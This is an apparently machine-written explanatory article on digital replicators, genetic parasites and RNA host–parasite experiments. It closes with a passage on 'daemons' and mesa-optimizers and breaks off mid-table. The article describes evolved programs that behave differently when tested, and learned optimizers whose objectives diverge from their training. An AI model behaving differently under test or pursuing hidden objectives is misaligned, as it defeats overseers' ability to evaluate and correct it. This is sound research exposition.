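| Language | Memory | Copier | Result from random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forth | Pairs of 64-byte tapes | One byte is enough | Takeover within 1,000 epochs in almost all of 1,000 runs |
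| Forth with other instructions | One tape of 65,536 bytes | Typically seven working instructions | Lasting replicators after about 180 billion instructions |
| Intel 8080 machine code | One long tape | Two bytes, repeated | Replicators, seemingly always of this form |
| Zilog Z80 machine code | Grid of 16-byte tapes | Stack-based, later block-copying | Often several takeovers in a row |
| SUBLEQ | Pairs of tapes | 60 bytes, written by hand | None in billions of executions |
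| RSUBLEQ4 | Pairs of tapes | 25 bytes, written by hand | None in billions of executions |

### Forth

Forth programs keep their working numbers on a stack, and an instruction can use the top number as the position to read or write. In the version for paired tapes, one instruction copies the byte at that position to the same position on the neighbouring tape. If the stack is empty, it copies the first byte. A tape that begins with this instruction copies it to the start of its neighbour, which can then do the same. One random tape in 256 begins with this instruction, so a soup of 131,072 random tapes would contain about 500 of these one-byte replicators before any program ran.

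The language supplies nearly everything the one-byte copier needs, since the instruction has the exact distance to the other tape built in. Random tapes also contain far more working code in this Forth than in BFF, because about 80% of byte values are valid instructions, compared with 4% in BFF. Replicators that copied whole tapes soon appeared and built on the one-byte copier. On a two-dimensional grid, one replicator first filled the space, and later several slightly different ones coexisted.

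Replicators stopped emerging when the researchers moved Forth to one long tape, even though they tried two adaptations of the same instructions. A hand-written replicator placed in the long tape still filled it, grew more complex and persisted. Replicators did emerge with a different set of instructions. Short chains of instructions that copied without a loop appeared within seconds, but they spread only locally before mutations broke them. Replicators with loops, which took over the whole tape, generally took about a minute, or 180 billion instructions, to appear.

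These runs don't show how much self-modification contributed. The simulator made one mutation per 400,000 instructions, or 450,000 mutations in 180 billion instructions, which is about seven for every byte on the tape. Each mutation wrote a valid instruction, so mutation alone could have replaced nearly all the original random bytes with valid ones.

The successful replicators usually had a long front part that did nothing, followed by a short copying loop. Execution started at random places on the tape, and starting in the middle of a copying loop usually caused an error. A long front part made this less likely but left time for fewer copies in each run.

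### Two real processors

The Intel 8080 and the Zilog Z80 are 1970s microprocessors, and nobody designed their machine code with replicators in mind. The 8080 replicators on a long tape repeated two bytes, such as 01 C5 (in hexadecimal). The byte 01 loads the next two bytes into a pair of registers, and C5 writes that pair to the stack. A processor that reads 01 C5 01 C5 therefore loads C5 and 01, then writes them to memory, which extends the alternating pattern. If execution starts on a C5 instead, the processor usually writes two zeros first, which the 8080 treats as instructions to do nothing. The pattern needs no loop, and no looping replicator appeared in the 8080 runs.

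The Z80 experiment used 16-byte tapes on a grid. The simulator joined neighbouring tapes and ran each pair for 256 steps. The stack began at the end of the joined memory, so anything the first program wrote to the stack landed on the second program's tape. Copiers that used the stack appeared first and formed groups of coexisting variants. Replicators using `LDIR` or `LDDR`, single instructions that copy a whole block of memory, usually displaced them later.

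### SUBLEQ

SUBLEQ has only one instruction, yet it can carry out any computation. Each instruction consists of three numbers, a, b and c. RSUBLEQ4, a variant that the researchers designed to make copying shorter, uses four numbers and counts positions from the current instruction, p:

```
SUBLEQ      M[a] = M[a] - M[b]
            if M[a] <= 0, go to c; otherwise continue

RSUBLEQ4    M[p+a] = M[p+b] - M[p+c]
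            if the result <= 0, go to p+d; otherwise continue
```

SUBLEQ has no copy instruction, so a program has to build one from subtractions. To copy x into y, it can set y and a spare cell z to zero by subtracting each from itself, subtract x from z to get −x, and subtract that from y to get x. These four instructions take 12 bytes to copy one byte, and a replicator must also move on to the next byte and repeat. In RSUBLEQ4, one instruction can copy a byte by subtracting zero from it and storing the result elsewhere.

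The shortest replicators the researchers could write were 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in RSUBLEQ4. When they planted one in a soup, replicators often took over quickly. A soup that started from random bytes was still almost uniformly random after billions of executions.

Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, warned against assuming that a replicator will dominate any system that contains one. Suppose two mirror-image molecules each help form more of their own kind from shared building blocks, and both can break down again. Even if one kind has a large head start, it breaks down faster because there is more of it, and the two end up equally common. This argument applies to physical systems that can reach thermodynamic equilibrium, but in the Google soups no reverse process restores a program that another has overwritten.

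### The length conjecture

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues noted that the first replicators to emerge in other languages were much shorter than 25 bytes. They concluded that the length of a working replicator is critical to how likely one is to arise, but probably isn't the only factor. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, only about one random 25-byte string in 10<sup>60</sup> would work.

That figure probably overstates the difficulty. The 25-byte program is the shortest anyone has written, but shorter ones may exist. The difficulty also depends more on how many bytes must be correct than on the program's length, and some of the 25 may work with several values. In Avida, only about five of the 15 instructions in a typical replicator had to be right.

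SUBLEQ also differs from the other languages in that code run by accident mostly leaves the soup as random as before, because subtracting one random byte from an unrelated one gives another random byte. In BFF, accidental copying made the mixture of bytes more favourable to replicators. SUBLEQ may therefore fail to produce replicators because its copiers are long, because its soup never drifts toward a better mixture, or both. The failed versions of Forth on a long tape are a further reason for caution, because changing how instructions addressed memory was enough to stop replicators from emerging in a language that otherwise produced them easily.

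An experimenter could use the detector that Knierim and colleagues built to count the replicators among random tapes in each language, then test whether soups produce replicators sooner in the languages where they are more common. Cotler and colleagues mention that John Koza found replicators by random search among Lisp programs. Random search would probably find none in RSUBLEQ4, even among billions of tapes, but the experimenter could instead change the bytes of the 25-byte replicator one at a time to learn how many are needed for replication.

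A stronger test would use a series of invented languages whose shortest copiers range from a few bytes to 25 bytes. If two languages had equally common replicators but one soup produced them much sooner, something besides length would have to explain the difference. Adding a copy instruction to SUBLEQ would also be informative, but it would change the soup's behaviour as well as shorten the copier. The detector should also check every program in the soup, so that it catches replicators that die out.

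### Copiers that leave room for other code

Once replicators exist, the language also affects which kind wins. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* studied this in Z80 code, using a soup of 524,288 32-byte programs. The researchers divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and assigned each niche a polynomial such as 2n or n³ + n² + n.

Before a program interacted with another, the simulator ran it alone on three input values. If all three answers were correct, its chance of interacting rose from 0.3 to 1, minus a penalty for the number of steps it had used. Solving the problem only gave a program more chances to run its own copying code. Partners were usually neighbours in the same niche, but 5% of the time the simulator drew one from the whole population.

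The first copiers to spread were of the type the researchers call Load–Push, which writes to the stack in the same way as the 8080 replicators. Each load and push copies only two bytes, and there is no loop, so a Load–Push copier fills its whole tape with copying code. As these copiers spread, the number of solved problems fell, because they overwrote programs that could solve them. The number recovered only after compact copiers using `LDIR` took over. The researchers later tested how well hand-made versions of the copiers withstood mutation:

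| Copier | Bytes of copying code | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Load–Push | 32 | Writes two bytes at a time to the stack |
| `LDD` | 11 | Copies one byte at a time in a loop |
| `LDIR` | 4 | Copies the whole tape with one instruction |

The order in the table is also the order of robustness, with `LDIR` the most robust. A random change to one byte hits the `LDIR` copier's working code one time in eight, but always hits the working code of a Load–Push copier. This advantage was enough for `LDIR` copiers to replace Load–Push copiers even when the researchers removed the problems. The replacement took longer without the problems, although every program could then interact whenever the simulator selected it. Solving problems speeds up the replacement because a compact copier has room for code that gets it more interactions.

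The researchers then disabled `LDIR` and two related instructions, which left only `LDD`. `LDD` copies a single byte, so a program has to write its own loop around it. `LDD` copiers still evolved and consistently took over when there were problems to solve, but much more slowly. They prevailed mainly because they were compact and the experiment rewarded the space this left free. Without the problems, they had not finished replacing Load–Push copiers after ten million epochs.

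Programs were worse at solving the problems when they had to carry copying code. In a comparison with 2,000 runs of each kind, programs copied by the simulator could use all 32 bytes for solving problems. They solved the quadratic problems in over 96% of runs on average, compared with about 50% to 60% for programs that had to copy themselves. On the cubic problems, the rates were 21% to 31% for programs copied by the simulator and 4% to 7% for those that copied themselves.

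Because of the penalty for extra steps, some programs unexpectedly evolved to copy themselves only when a certain register was zero. That register held the input during tests and was always zero during real interactions. Copying during a test used steps without any benefit, because the simulator discarded the copy. In one of these programs, the two bytes of the `LDIR` instruction normally served as the memory address in a longer instruction. When the register was zero, the program jumped into the middle of the longer instruction, and the processor ran the two bytes as `LDIR`. Tests with nonzero inputs would never have shown this program copying itself.

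### Stealing energy

These Z80 programs had no special way to exploit their neighbours. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) added one. Their soup had 16,384 programs of 32 bytes, and the two programs in a pair ran at the same time on a shared ring of memory. Each program received 24 units of energy per epoch, could store up to 255, and used one unit per instruction. The more energy a program had relative to its partner, the more often it ran the next instruction. A new instruction, `STEAL`, let a program take energy from its partner, but 20% of the energy taken was lost in the transfer.

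A compact replicator needs about 11 instructions to copy itself. If a program steals 16 units in total, its change in energy over one interaction is:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | +13 | −3 |
| **Program steals** | +25.8 | +9.8 |

Stealing benefits a program whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal end up with less than two that don't, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Jha and colleagues call the programs that don't steal cooperative, though these still reproduce by overwriting their neighbours. They call those that steal parasitic, but these carry their own copying code, so they are not parasites in the sense used for Tierra.

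Starting from random bytes, replicators emerged and rarely used `STEAL`, even when the simulator paired programs at random. When the researchers planted 1% replicators and 1% thieves in random soups without mutation, thieves stayed below 20% of the population. The main explanation the researchers offer is that thieves waste so much energy that a pair runs out before the thief finishes copying itself. In their simplified model, this happens when

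```
2e < L × (1 + (1 − α) × s)
```

where e is the energy each program receives per epoch, L the number of instructions needed to copy, α the share of stolen energy that reaches the thief, and s the amount stolen per instruction. With their usual values, the limit is s ≈ 17. In the runs without mutation, stealing did fall sharply between s = 16 and s = 32.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation poorly. They varied both α and s, and thieves averaged about 17% to 21% of the population at every value of α. The formula predicts that no pair would run out of energy at any of the amounts tested when α was 0.95, and that nearly every pair with a thief would when α was 0.25. Yet thieves averaged about 20% of the population in the first case and 21% in the second. The formula may fail here because it ignores energy saved from earlier epochs. Jha and colleagues also concluded that wasted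 energy could not be the whole explanation.

They suggest that the order of events also matters. In a simpler simulation without Z80 code, each agent either always stole or never did, and the one with more energy was more likely to replace the other. Thieves took over if the simulator compared energy levels after the theft, and non-thieves took over if it compared them before. When agents could also inherit different orders, non-thieves took over as long as two thieves together gained no energy.

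Stealing did spread through a large part of the population in one variation, where the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took a fixed 16 units. In another, the researchers disabled `STEAL` and took the energy for each instruction from the program whose memory it used. Some programs then evolved to copy themselves by running instructions in a neighbour's memory, using the neighbour's energy. This behaviour resembles Tierra's parasites more closely than stealing does, and it lasted almost exclusively on grids, where programs met the same neighbours repeatedly.

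Grids also helped when the energy supply varied from place to place. Programs on a grid kept more energy and evolved more complex code, while randomly paired populations stayed simple. In a further experiment, programs could gain energy by solving either a sum alone or a joint sum that used both partners' inputs. Solving alone yielded more energy whatever the partner did, but most programs came to favour the joint sum. When programs had to evolve their own way of sharing inputs, they solved the joint sum much less often.

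These results depend on programs having unrestricted access to each other's memory, a limitation that Jha and colleagues point out. In one recorded encounter, a thief stole from its partner twice and ended up with more energy. But the partner overwrote the beginning of the thief's code, which sent the thief's processor to an instruction that stopped it, and then began copying itself over the thief. Protected memory would have prevented both the overwriting and the copying.

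## Whether parasites are inevitable, in theory and in RNA experiments

Tierra produced parasites quickly, Avida's protected memory excluded them, and nobody reported any like Tierra's in the 2024 Google soups. This suggests that whether parasites emerge depends on the rules of the substrate. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argued instead that any evolving population of simple replicators will produce parasites and that no population can stay free of them permanently.

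The claim has strong support in biology. Nearly all cellular organisms carry genetic parasites, such as viruses and transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in a genome). In most environments, virus particles outnumber cells by 10 to 100 times. Koonin and colleagues put the share of DNA that comes from genetic parasites at no less than 50% in vertebrates and up to 90% in plants. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018), which all three of the earlier researchers co-wrote, gives "up to 50%" for mammals. These figures include all DNA left behind by parasites, so they don't show how much of it can still copy itself.

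The only exceptions that Koonin and colleagues mention are some bacteria with very small genomes that live as parasites or partners of other organisms. But all known cells share an ancestor and copy their genes in similar ways, so the pattern shows that parasites persist alongside this kind of copying machinery, not that every replicator must have them. Koonin and colleagues relied on a thought experiment for the general claim.

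### How a deletion creates a parasite

A molecule that encodes its own copier, an enzyme called a *replicase*, also needs a recognition signal, which lets the replicase identify the molecule as something to copy. In known organisms, this signal is much smaller than the genes for the replicase.

If a copying error deletes the part that encodes the replicase but leaves the recognition signal intact, the shortened molecule can't make a replicase, but its neighbours' replicases still recognize it. It also takes less time and material to copy than a complete molecule, so it multiplies faster. Tierra's first parasites lost their copy routine in much the same way. Competition among the parasites then favours still shorter ones, until in the extreme case only the signal remains. Viroids, tiny RNA molecules that cause diseases in plants and encode no proteins, come close to this limit.

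A replicator is safe from parasites that arise by deletion only if the recognition signal covers the entire region that encodes the replicase. Any deletion in that region then also damages the signal, so the replicase does not copy the shortened molecule. If the signal covers only part of the region, a molecule that keeps the signal and loses the rest can still multiply.

Koonin and colleagues argued that full overlap cannot last. Checking the whole molecule takes a replicase more resources than checking a short stretch, and the extra checking brings no benefit while there are no parasites. Replicators with a smaller signal should therefore outcompete the protected ones. Random change also shifts the population toward smaller signals, because far more sequences work with a loose signal than with a complete one. Once the signal has shrunk, a deletion can create a parasite again.

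They applied the same reasoning to defences that evolve later, such as immune systems. A perfect defence would have to distinguish a complete copy of the host from everything else, which amounts to full overlap in another form. Real defences sometimes attack the host, and in bacteria they keep out useful genes from other cells. Bacteria and other microbes lose defence genes significantly more often than other genes.

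### When a defence holds

An appendix to the 2017 paper turns the argument into two equations. R is the number of hosts and P the number of parasites:

```
dR/dt = R² · (1 − (R + P/q)/K) / (1 + αe)    −  dR·R
dP/dt = q·R·P · (1 − (R + P/q)/K) / (1 + e)  −  dP·P
```

The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | Carrying capacity, the number of hosts that the available resources could support |
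| q | How many times faster than a host a parasite can be copied; it also uses q times fewer resources |
| e | Strength of the hosts' defence, which divides the parasites' copying rate by 1 + e |
| α | Cost of the defence, which divides the hosts' own copying rate by 1 + αe |
| dR, dP (right-hand side) | Rates at which hosts and parasites decay |

Copying a host takes two hosts, one as the replicase and one as the template, so the hosts' copying rate depends on R². Copying a parasite takes one host and one parasite.

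Suppose that a few parasites enter a population of hosts whose copying and decay are in balance. The parasites die out only if

```
(1 + e) / (1 + αe)  >  q · dR/dP  ≈  q
```

where the approximation assumes that hosts and parasites decay equally fast. In words, the defence must slow the parasite, relative to the host, by more than the parasite's shortness speeds it up. Without any defence, e is 0 and the left side is 1, so any parasite that copies faster than the host can invade.

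Take α = 0.1 and q = 3. The condition becomes 1 + e > 3 + 0.3e, so e must exceed about 2.9. At that strength the host copies at 78% of its undefended rate, and the defence has cut the parasite from three times that rate to the same 78%. The price rises steeply for faster parasites:

| Parasite's advantage, q | Defence needed, e | Host's copying rate, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 89% |
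| 3 | 2.9 | 78% |
| 5 | 8 | 56% |
| 9 | 80 | 11% |
| 10 or more | No defence is enough | – |

The limit at 10 exists because the left side of the condition approaches 1/α as e grows, but never reaches it. A defence that burdens the hosts too heavily can also kill them even without parasites. Hosts need to meet each other to reproduce, so a sparse population decays faster than it copies itself. In the model, hosts can sustain themselves only if K is at least 4·dR·(1 + αe).

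Berezovskaya and colleagues worked out what these equations predict in the long run. The growth of both populations depends on the number of hosts multiplied by the share of resources still unused. Hosts hold steady at one value of this product and parasites at another, and the two values match only by coincidence. Barring that coincidence, hosts and parasites never coexist at steady numbers. A weak parasite dies out, and a strong one drives the hosts to extinction and then disappears.

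This analysis also showed that a parasite-free population is stable as long as it has an effective defence that imposes little burden. The instability that Koonin and colleagues described comes entirely from the loss of the defence when parasites are absent, which the equations cannot represent because they treat e and α as fixed.

The defence would not necessarily be lost. The model places it in the replicase, which copies any molecule with the right signal. In a well-mixed population, a host whose replicase was less selective and used fewer resources would speed up its neighbours' copying as much as its own. It would gain an advantage only if its replicase mostly copied its relatives, for example because they shared a compartment. Random mutation could still erode the defence without any such advantage.

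Berezovskaya and colleagues had to make the parasite less like its host to get lasting coexistence. They assumed that the parasite, like many viruses and transposons, takes what it needs from the host instead of competing for resources outside it. For a middle range of q, the two populations then either reach a steady state or keep rising and falling.

### The reviewers' objections

In a review published with the 2017 paper, Eric van Nimwegen of the Biozentrum in Basel agreed that evolution makes parasite-free populations hard to maintain, but he disputed much of the paper's reasoning.

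Van Nimwegen objected mainly to the physics. Koonin and colleagues had invoked Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. They concluded that a defence always uses energy, because it must store and erase information about what it is checking. Van Nimwegen called this irrelevant. He argued that replicators live by taking energy from their surroundings and using it to make copies, so there is no reason to expect evolution to minimize the energy they use. Nor does the second law of thermodynamics determine the direction of evolution in a system that constantly consumes energy.

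Koonin and colleagues replied that selection does favour using fewer resources when resources are limited, and that copying as fast as possible would cause too many errors. They kept the physical argument but added the assumption that the system is close to equilibrium, and they changed "thermodynamic instability" to "evolutionary instability" in the title.

Van Nimwegen seems right that the argument doesn't need thermodynamics. The condition for resisting invasion holds for any value of α, whatever the source of the cost. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, and the paper says real costs are many orders of magnitude higher. Landauer's principle therefore shows only that α is not exactly zero, and a cost that small would hardly affect which replicators survive.

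He also questioned whether copying errors are unavoidable, since a cell can make copying arbitrarily accurate by using energy to proofread. The bacterium *E. coli* makes about one error in every thousand copies of its genome. Koonin and colleagues answered that energy is always limited and that *E. coli* is the product of more than three billion years of evolution, partly under pressure from parasites. They added that accurate copying doesn't prevent a genome from losing whole genes when strands recombine. This is the stronger reply, because the argument that parasites are inevitable depends on deletions, not on errors in single letters, and it needs very few deletions, since a parasite that arises once can then multiply.

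Van Nimwegen proposed a stable population that the paper had not considered, in which some replicators have working defences and mutants with faulty defences support a population of parasites. The well-defended replicators would keep their defences because the parasites would make them worthwhile. Koonin and colleagues called this highly complex and said there was no evidence that it was plausible, but that doesn't rule it out. Such a population would contradict the claim that good defences must decay, but it would still contain parasites.

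Another reviewer, Yitzhak Pilpel of the Weizmann Institute, suggested that a host could protect itself, without any disadvantage to itself, by placing the recognition signal inside the replicase gene. Koonin and colleagues answered that only complete overlap gives protection. They also conceded to van Nimwegen that they had not proved mathematically that parasites are inevitable and had not covered every conceivable replicator.

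### Viral RNA that lost its genes

The idea that parasites arise by deletion came from test-tube experiments in the 1960s. Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) mixed its RNA with purified Qβ replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes they moved 8% of the mixture to a tube of fresh replicase and building blocks, and repeated the transfer 74 times. They gradually cut the time in each tube to 5 minutes to favor molecules that were copied faster.

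The RNA could no longer produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its original length. It took up building blocks 2.6 times as fast as the full viral RNA, and because its molecules were shorter, new ones formed 15 times as fast. Mills and colleagues noted that the replicase could not finish copying random fragments of the viral RNA. The surviving molecules must therefore have kept whatever the replicase needs to recognize and copy them.

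The experiment shows how quickly selection for fast replication can remove genes that a replicator doesn't need. It cannot show what happens to hosts, because there were none. The experimenters supplied the replicase in every tube, so a molecule could lose the gene for it without any disadvantage, and the system could not collapse no matter how short the RNA became.

### RNA that encodes its own copier

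A group led by Norikazu Ichihashi, now at the University of Tokyo, built a system in which losing the gene does matter. Its host is an RNA of about 2,040 nucleotides (the units of RNA) that encodes the main part of the Qβ replicase. The researchers add purified components from *E. coli* that can read a gene and make the protein it describes. These components can make the replicase only if the host RNA is present, and the replicase then copies the RNA.

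Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, enclosed this mixture in about two billion water droplets in oil, each roughly 2 micrometres across. They began with a single type of host, about three molecules per droplet. In each round they kept the droplets warm for five hours, replaced 80% of them with fresh droplets that contained no RNA, and stirred the mixture hard so that droplets merged and split. They ran 120 rounds, for a total of 600 hours.

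A parasite of about 220 nucleotides, which had lost the entire replicase gene, appeared within two rounds. For roughly the first 35 rounds, host and parasite numbers rose and fell in fairly regular cycles, with the parasites more numerous. The hosts then became more common, probably because mutations in their replicase made it worse at copying this parasite. Two longer parasites, of about 1,070 and 510 nucleotides, appeared later.

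To see whether hosts and parasites had adapted to each other, the researchers put individual types together in equal amounts for three hours:

| Host | Parasite | Growth of the parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 220 nucleotides, from round 13 | About 200-fold |
| From round 99 | 220 nucleotides, from round 13 | Negligible |
| From round 99 | 1,070 nucleotides, from round 99 | About 20-fold |
| From round 115 | 1,070 nucleotides, from round 99 | Less than twofold |
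| From round 115 | 510 nucleotides, from round 115 | About 20-fold |

The original host did not double when grown with the 220-nucleotide parasite, but the host from round 99 grew about 700-fold with it. Each new host could suppress the previous parasite, and each new parasite could multiply alongside the current host.

The later parasites were longer, although shorter RNA copies faster. Furubayashi and colleagues suggest that the hosts evolved a replicase that relied more on a recognition site in the middle of the replicase gene. The 220-nucleotide parasite had lost that site, but the new parasites had kept part of it. If this is right, the hosts had moved part of their recognition signal into the replicase gene, much as Pilpel proposed. Parasites still arose, as Koonin and colleagues had predicted, but keeping part of the site made them longer, which reduced their speed advantage. The host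 was about nine times as long as the first parasite, but only four times as long as the 510-nucleotide parasite and twice as long as the 1,070-nucleotide one.

All of these results came from a single run. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, extended it to 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours, and ran two more experiments that branched off at round 76. In the main run, the shares of different host types swung between almost nothing and nearly 100% until about round 190. After that, three lines of hosts and two of parasites persisted together. The replicase of one host could copy all the others, and another host depended largely on it. One parasite multiplied only beside that first host, while the other could use the replicases of all three. The two additional experiments also ended with several hosts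 and parasites coexisting fairly stably, but with different mutations.

In these experiments, parasites arose from a host that contained none, and they persisted without destroying the hosts. This agrees with Koonin and colleagues about the emergence and persistence of parasites, but not with the first equations, which would have predicted either a parasite-free population or a collapse.

### Why mixing leads to collapse and compartments prevent it

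In a well-mixed volume, a host has no better access to the replicase it produces than a parasite does. Parasites therefore take a growing share of the copying until hosts decay faster than they are copied. Once the hosts are gone, no new replicase is made. Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution of reproducers and replicators at the origin of life*, calculated that hosts and parasites both die out whenever the parasite's copying rate, divided by its decay rate, exceeds the same ratio for the host. The two can coexist only if the ratios are exactly equal.

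*Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell* followed a DNA replicator that carried a gene for its own copying, both in open solution and inside liposomes, which are tiny bubbles enclosed by a membrane. In open solution, short copies appeared by the second round, and self-replication had stopped completely by the sixth. Inside liposomes, the full-length DNA survived for at least five rounds. Five rounds is a short test, but in open solution the short copies had begun to displace the full-length DNA well before then.

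Compartments help because a parasite can use only the replicase in its own droplet. If parasites scatter at random and average one per droplet, about 37% of droplets contain none, and hosts multiply in those. If parasites average three per droplet, only 5% of droplets are free of them, so hosts become scarce. Many parasites then end up in droplets without a host, where they cannot multiply, and each round's dilution removes most of them. The hosts recover and the cycle repeats. Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, reported such oscillations in the first 43 rounds of the RNA experiment. Tierra's search limit similarly restricted parasites to the copying code of nearby hosts.

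The protection has limits. Furubayashi and Ichihashi found in *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles* that survival depends on how many droplets the experimenter removes each round, how thoroughly the droplets mix and how large the population is. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) covers newer work from Ichihashi's group. According to the headline, the main finding is that too much mixing wipes out the RNA.

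*Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* notes that droplets that merge every round separate replicators only temporarily. Compartments that grow and divide would keep their contents together for longer. Selection can then act on whole compartments, because those with too many parasites grow slowly and leave fewer descendants.

Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, simulated such compartments, or protocells. Each protocell needed several kinds of gene to grow and could not reproduce if any kind was missing. The researchers made 25% of the genes parasites, which contributed nothing and copied 50% faster than useful genes. The parasites' share began to fall in the second generation, and they had practically disappeared after about 16 generations. The same happened at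 every setting they tried.

Szilágyi and colleagues explain that the parasites vanished completely because mutation never created new ones in the model. If new parasites appeared regularly, a small number would be expected to persist. The result therefore contradicts Koonin and colleagues less than it first seems to. It is evidence against the claim that parasites accumulate, but provides little evidence about whether they emerge.

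It may also have made the parasites too weak. Szilágyi and colleagues considered a 50% advantage unrealistically high, but in the droplet experiments the first parasite grew 200-fold while its host less than doubled. Each gene in their model has 100 nucleotides, and the replicase recognizes only 20 of them. A parasite that kept only those 20 would be a fifth as long as a useful gene.

Babajanyan and colleagues tested protocells against parasites that copied 100 times faster than the hosts. The outcome depended on how much copying happened inside a protocell between divisions. With little copying, protocells that contained only hosts arose by chance and took over. With 15 times as much, the parasites spread first, and then protocells with no replicators won.

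How the protocells divided also mattered, and those that divided their contents equally always lost. Suppose a protocell has nine hosts and nine parasites, and each daughter can receive any number of each, from none to all, with equal probability. A particular daughter then gets at least two hosts and no parasites about 8% of the time, whereas equal division never produces such a daughter. Like Szilágyi and colleagues, the researchers left out mutations that turn hosts into parasites.

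Hyperparasites can also drive out parasites, as they did in Tierra. *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* models a similar effect in networks of RNA molecules.

### Which premises fail for designed software

A computer can check every byte of a program with little computation, although Koonin and colleagues assumed that checking a whole replicator takes a lot of resources, which may be true for an enzyme. The computer calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the whole program and compares it with a list of approved fingerprints. Deleting or changing any part of the program changes the fingerprint, so this check provides the full overlap that the thought experiment requires. Calculating a hash takes about one pass through the program, as copying does.

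In the equations, a defence slows copying in proportion to its strength, but the slowdown from a hash check hardly depends on how reliable the check is. If a check slows copying by 5% and lets through one unapproved program in a million, 1 + αe is 1.05 and 1 + e is a million. A parasite would then have to copy about 950,000 times faster than an approved program to invade.

The defence also need not evolve. In the thought experiment it belongs to the hosts, so it mutates along with them, and hosts that lose it save the resources it used. A check in an operating system or processor is separate from the programs it examines. It doesn't reproduce or compete with them, and a program that would run faster without the check cannot remove it unless a fault in the system gives the program access. Avida's ban on running other programs' code, for example, lasted as long as the experimenters left it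 in place.

A computer's owner may still switch off a defence that slows the machine down if nothing has gone wrong for years, especially if the owner competes on cost. This resembles the loss of defences in the thought experiment, but an owner, unlike a population of RNA, can anticipate the danger and keep the defence on.

The argument applies more strongly to systems whose programs are supposed to change. A list of approved fingerprints requires someone to approve each program in advance. If programs may rewrite themselves or one another, the copier has to accept versions that nobody has seen, using a looser test such as whether the program still does its job. A parasite then only has to pass that test, and some Z80 programs had already evolved to behave differently during tests. Full overlap has the same drawback in RNA, where it would block every mutation in the replicase gene, including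 useful ones.

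## Unplanned agents inside large searches and simulations

A hash check can confirm that a computer is running an approved program, but not what that program will produce. For example, the approved program might be a search that tests millions of other programs and keeps the highest-scoring one. The owner approves the search without having seen the program it selects, which could compare options and pursue a goal nobody gave it. Like a parasite in an artificial life experiment, the selected program would be unplanned, but it would not need to copy itself.

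### Daemons and mesa-optimizers

In the Arbital article *Optimization daemons*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a program a *daemon* of the process that produced it. According to the LessWrong Wiki page of the same name, the article dates from about 2016, and Wei Dai had raised a similar idea in 2003.

Yudkowsky's main example is evolution. Natural selection favours DNA that reproduces well, and in one lineage it produced brains that can plan. At first, the goals those brains pursued correlated with having descendants. Once people began to share what they had learned, their abilities grew so quickly that pursuing those goals no longer reliably led to more copies of their DNA. Yudkowsky calls humans daemons of natural selection. He feared that an AI might heavily optimize one of its own internal systems and lose control to a daemon that pursued, for instance, something that had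 previously correlated with the amount of free memory.

According to Yudkowsky, a search won't produce daemons if it is knowably too weak, or if its candidates are too simple to be daemons. His other two remedies rely on the AI that runs the search to recognize the danger and avoid it, or to create only programs that share all its goals and safety properties.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, replaced the word "daemon", which they found misleading and too suggestive of a person, with "mesa-optimizer". They define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. In machine learning,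 the training process is the *base optimizer*. If it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

Training selects a network by its behavior, so the network's own objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and both objectives produce the same behavior in training. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

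### When training would favour a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the pressure toward mesa-optimizers grows with the variety of situations a program must handle. They measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total. If the program must handle N situations that each need a completely different policy, the selection applied to each one is

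```
(P − f(x)) / N  +  x
```

Here x is the amount of searching the program does when it meets a situation, and f(x) is the amount of training needed to produce a program that can do that much. The remaining training is divided among all N situations, but the program can apply all of its own search to the one it faces. Adding another bit of search is therefore worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training.

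For illustration, let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x². The best choice of x is then:

| Situations, N | Program's own search, x | Training per situation | Total | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Search makes almost no difference when there are two situations, but the best program relies on it entirely when there are 200. The formula exaggerates the effect because real situations have much in common, and a rule learned in one often works in another.

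Other features of the task and the training also matter:

| Feature | Expected effect on mesa-optimizers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
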